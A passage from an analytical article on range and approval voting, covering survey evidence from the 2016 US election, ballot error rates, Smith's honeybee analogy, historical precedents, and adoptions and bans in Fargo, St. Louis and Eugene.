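| Clinton | 50.1% | 39.8% | 2.33 | 2.32 |
| Trump | 42.0% | 33.7% | 1.89 | 2.00 |
| Johnson (Libertarian) | 20.7% | 12.2% | 1.59 | 1.50 |
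| Stein (Green) | 11.5% | 5.1% | 1.30 | 1.21 |

When the list grew from four candidates to nine, approvals fell sharply but scores hardly changed. About 36 per cent of the nine-candidate group chose one of the five extra names in the plurality question. If these people had rescaled their ballots around their new favourite, the scores of the original four should have dropped noticeably. They didn't, so most people seem to score candidates against a standard that doesn't depend on the list, as Hillinger assumed. Approval ballots were more like Arrow's rescaled utilities, presumably because people with more choices became pickier about whom to approve.

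Respondents had no reason to vote tactically in a survey, but their ballot scores still differed from their honest assessments. The average score on the nine-candidate range ballot was 1.78, against 1.41 for the honest assessments. On the shorter list, the averages were closer, at 1.77 and 1.58. Igersheim and colleagues stress how similar the two distributions look and conclude that there was little or no strategic voting. Still, the gap suggests that some people are more generous when they fill in a ballot than when they give an opinion.

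Americans were also less likely than the French to approve more than one candidate. Nearly three quarters approved only one from the list of four candidates, and half approved only one from the list of nine. In the French trials this share never exceeded 25 per cent. Igersheim and colleagues suggest that French voters are more used to choosing among several serious candidates, because the first round of their presidential elections has many candidates.

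Smith has claimed that small-party candidates do much better against the two major parties with scores than with approvals, often by a factor of ten to 50. The survey found a smaller, fourfold advantage for Jill Stein of the Green Party. With nine candidates, she had 13 per cent as many approvals as Clinton and an average score 52 per cent as high. Smith regards this advantage as a "nursery" for new parties. But a Gallup poll that year found that two thirds of Americans did not know who Stein was, so part of her score probably reflects the reluctance to give unknown candidates low scores that the French trials found.

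### Time, errors and ease of use

*Range Voting and the Mathematics of Democracy* (Smith, 2009) lists fewer spoiled ballots among the surprises of letting people try range voting. Elsewhere, Smith has collected evidence that score ballots are also quicker and easier to understand, though much of it comes from settings quite unlike an election.

His evidence on speed comes mainly from two sources. William Poundstone's 2008 account describes experiments related to Hot or Not, a website where people rated the attractiveness of strangers in photographs. Scoring a picture on ten levels took less time than making a yes-or-no judgment or putting two pictures in order. A 1979 marketing study by Munson and McIntyre found that ranking took three times as long as scoring. Both sources support the idea that scoring is quick when people react to one item at a time, but they don't show how long voters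 need to score candidates whose policies they have to recall or look up.

Smith concludes from three surveys that people found score ballots easier to understand than plurality, approval or ranked ballots. One survey questioned participants in the French trials of 2007, another was taken after a ranked-ballot election in San Francisco, and the third after the American presidential election of 2008. But comparing answers from different countries and elections is risky, and the French respondents had volunteered to try the new ballot.

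The figures on errors need the same caution. Smith reports that 9 per cent of ballots were spoiled in San Francisco's 2004 ranked-choice election, seven times the plurality rate, and that Minneapolis had four times the plurality rate in 2009. Those figures count against ranking but don't directly measure errors on score ballots. For score ballots he relies on exit polls in which voters filled in a mock ballot. These produced about a third as many faulty ballots as plurality. The error rate per individual entry was less than a tenth of plurality's, though a score ballot has more entries.

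The French trial of 2012 provides a check because the same polling stations held an official vote and Baujard and colleagues reported the blank and invalid ballots.

| | Ballots | Blank or invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Official vote, one name | 4,319 | 1.8% |
| Approval, all three places | 2,340 | 4.0% |
| −1, 0, 1, Louvigny | 930 | 1.2% |
| 0, 1, 2, Saint-Étienne | 387 | 3.4% |
| 0 to 20, Strasbourg | 1,023 | 6.5% |

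Overall, 3.9 per cent of the score ballots were blank or invalid, about twice the official rate. The comparison is unfair to the trial, since some people may have taken a ballot out of politeness and then lost interest. Strasbourg voters also spoiled 5.6 per cent of their approval ballots, so the long scale is only part of the reason for the high rate there. Baujard and colleagues still think that 21 levels were complex enough to put some people off, and they advise caution about rules that take too much time. A short score ballot appears to be about as easy to fill in as an ordinary one, but there is no good evidence that it reduces errors in real elections.

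### Honeybees

Smith's most unusual argument concerns insects. When a honeybee colony splits, a swarm leaves with the old queen to find a new home. Scouts inspect possible sites, then return and dance to recruit other scouts to inspect them, dancing longer for better sites. Smith regards this as range voting with blanks allowed, since each scout in effect scores only the sites it has visited. Certain ants choose a new nest in a similar way.

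Smith treats these decisions as a natural experiment. By his estimate, bees have held about 10¹⁶ such elections over 100 million years, and a colony that chooses badly is likely to die. He argues that if another simple method produced better choices, colonies using it should have taken over. He adds that bees could easily have evolved a runoff like STAR's if it had helped even slightly.

The argument offers some evidence about combining information. The scouts all make rough estimates of the same thing, the quality of a cavity, and adding up many estimates reduces the error. Rankings would not record how much better one site seemed than another, and a scout that has seen only one site has nothing to rank.

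But the bees in a swarm share an interest. They will all live in the same nest and depend on the same queen to reproduce, so a scout gains nothing by exaggerating in favour of a site that is worse for the rest. The question of whether one voter's 9 means as much as another's doesn't arise in a swarm either. The main purpose of a runoff is to limit the damage from exaggeration, so the lack of one among bees is no evidence against using one for people.

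The comparison with an election is also loose. Scouts do not all score the same list, and no one adds up their scores. Support for a good site grows as recruits go to see it, until enough bees have gathered there for the swarm to move. A closer human parallel would be a group of engineers who inspect several sites for a bridge and all want the safest one. Scores suit that kind of decision, but the bees' behavior is no reason to expect the same result in a group whose members want different things.

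### Older public uses

Hardly any public elections have used range voting in its full form, with one office to fill and a scale of several levels, though several places have used related methods.

From 1268 to 1797 the Republic of Venice elected its doge, or head of state, through a long series of lotteries and votes. In the last stage a small group of nobles voted on each candidate separately. Marji Lines analysed the procedure as approval voting in 1986, while Smith counts it as range voting with three levels. Smith also links the method to the republic's long life and good record on justice. But Venice also had wealth, a lagoon and a closed ruling class, so this one case can't show what the ballot contributed.

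In Latvia, voters choose a party list for parliament and can then mark a plus beside a candidate's name, cross it out or leave it alone. This is a three-level score, but it only helps decide which of the party's candidates take the seats it has won. Voters cannot use it to compare candidates from different parties, as range voting is meant to allow. Greece elected its parliament by a form of approval voting from 1864 until the 1920s. The United Nations Security Council uses three options, "encourage", "discourage" and "no opinion", in its straw polls on candidates for Secretary-General, but a permanent member can veto a candidate whatever the total.

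### Fargo, St. Louis and Eugene

In November 2018 voters in Fargo, North Dakota, made their city the first in the United States to adopt approval voting. Candidates for the city commission had been winning crowded races with small shares of the vote. Fargo first used the new ballot in June 2020.

St. Louis, Missouri, followed in November 2020, when 68 per cent of voters supported the change. There, the two candidates with the most approvals in a non-partisan primary meet in a general election a month later. In the first mayoral primary under the new rules, in March 2021, the four candidates received approvals from about 57, 46, 39 and 14 per cent of voters, or 1.6 approvals per ballot. Igersheim and colleagues found 1.24 for four candidates among survey respondents who approved anyone. Some voters therefore do approve more than one candidate in a binding election, though the total is not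 enough to tell how many approved only one. The leader, Tishaura Jones, narrowly won the general election against Cara Spencer. Four years later Spencer beat Jones in both rounds.

The second round makes St. Louis less useful as a test of approval voting on its own, because voters who like two candidates can approve both and still have a chance to choose between them later. Neither city asked voters to rank the candidates or score them on a longer scale, so the official results cannot show whether approval voting elected someone who would have lost under another rule.

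STAR has had less success. Voters in Lane County, Oregon, narrowly rejected it in 2018. In May 2024 voters in Eugene, the county's largest city, rejected it for mayoral and council elections by nearly two to one.

Since 2022 more than a dozen states have banned ranked-choice voting, and some of the bans also affect other kinds of ballot. North Dakota's legislature passed a ban on both ranked-choice and approval voting in 2023, but Governor Doug Burgum vetoed it. His successor, Kelly Armstrong, signed a similar ban in April 2025, which ended approval voting in Fargo after three regular city elections. In November 2024 Missouri voters amended their constitution to ban ranked ballots and limit people to one vote for each seat. The amendment exempted cities that already had a system like the one in St. Louis, which used approval voting again in March 2025 to choose its finalists for mayor.
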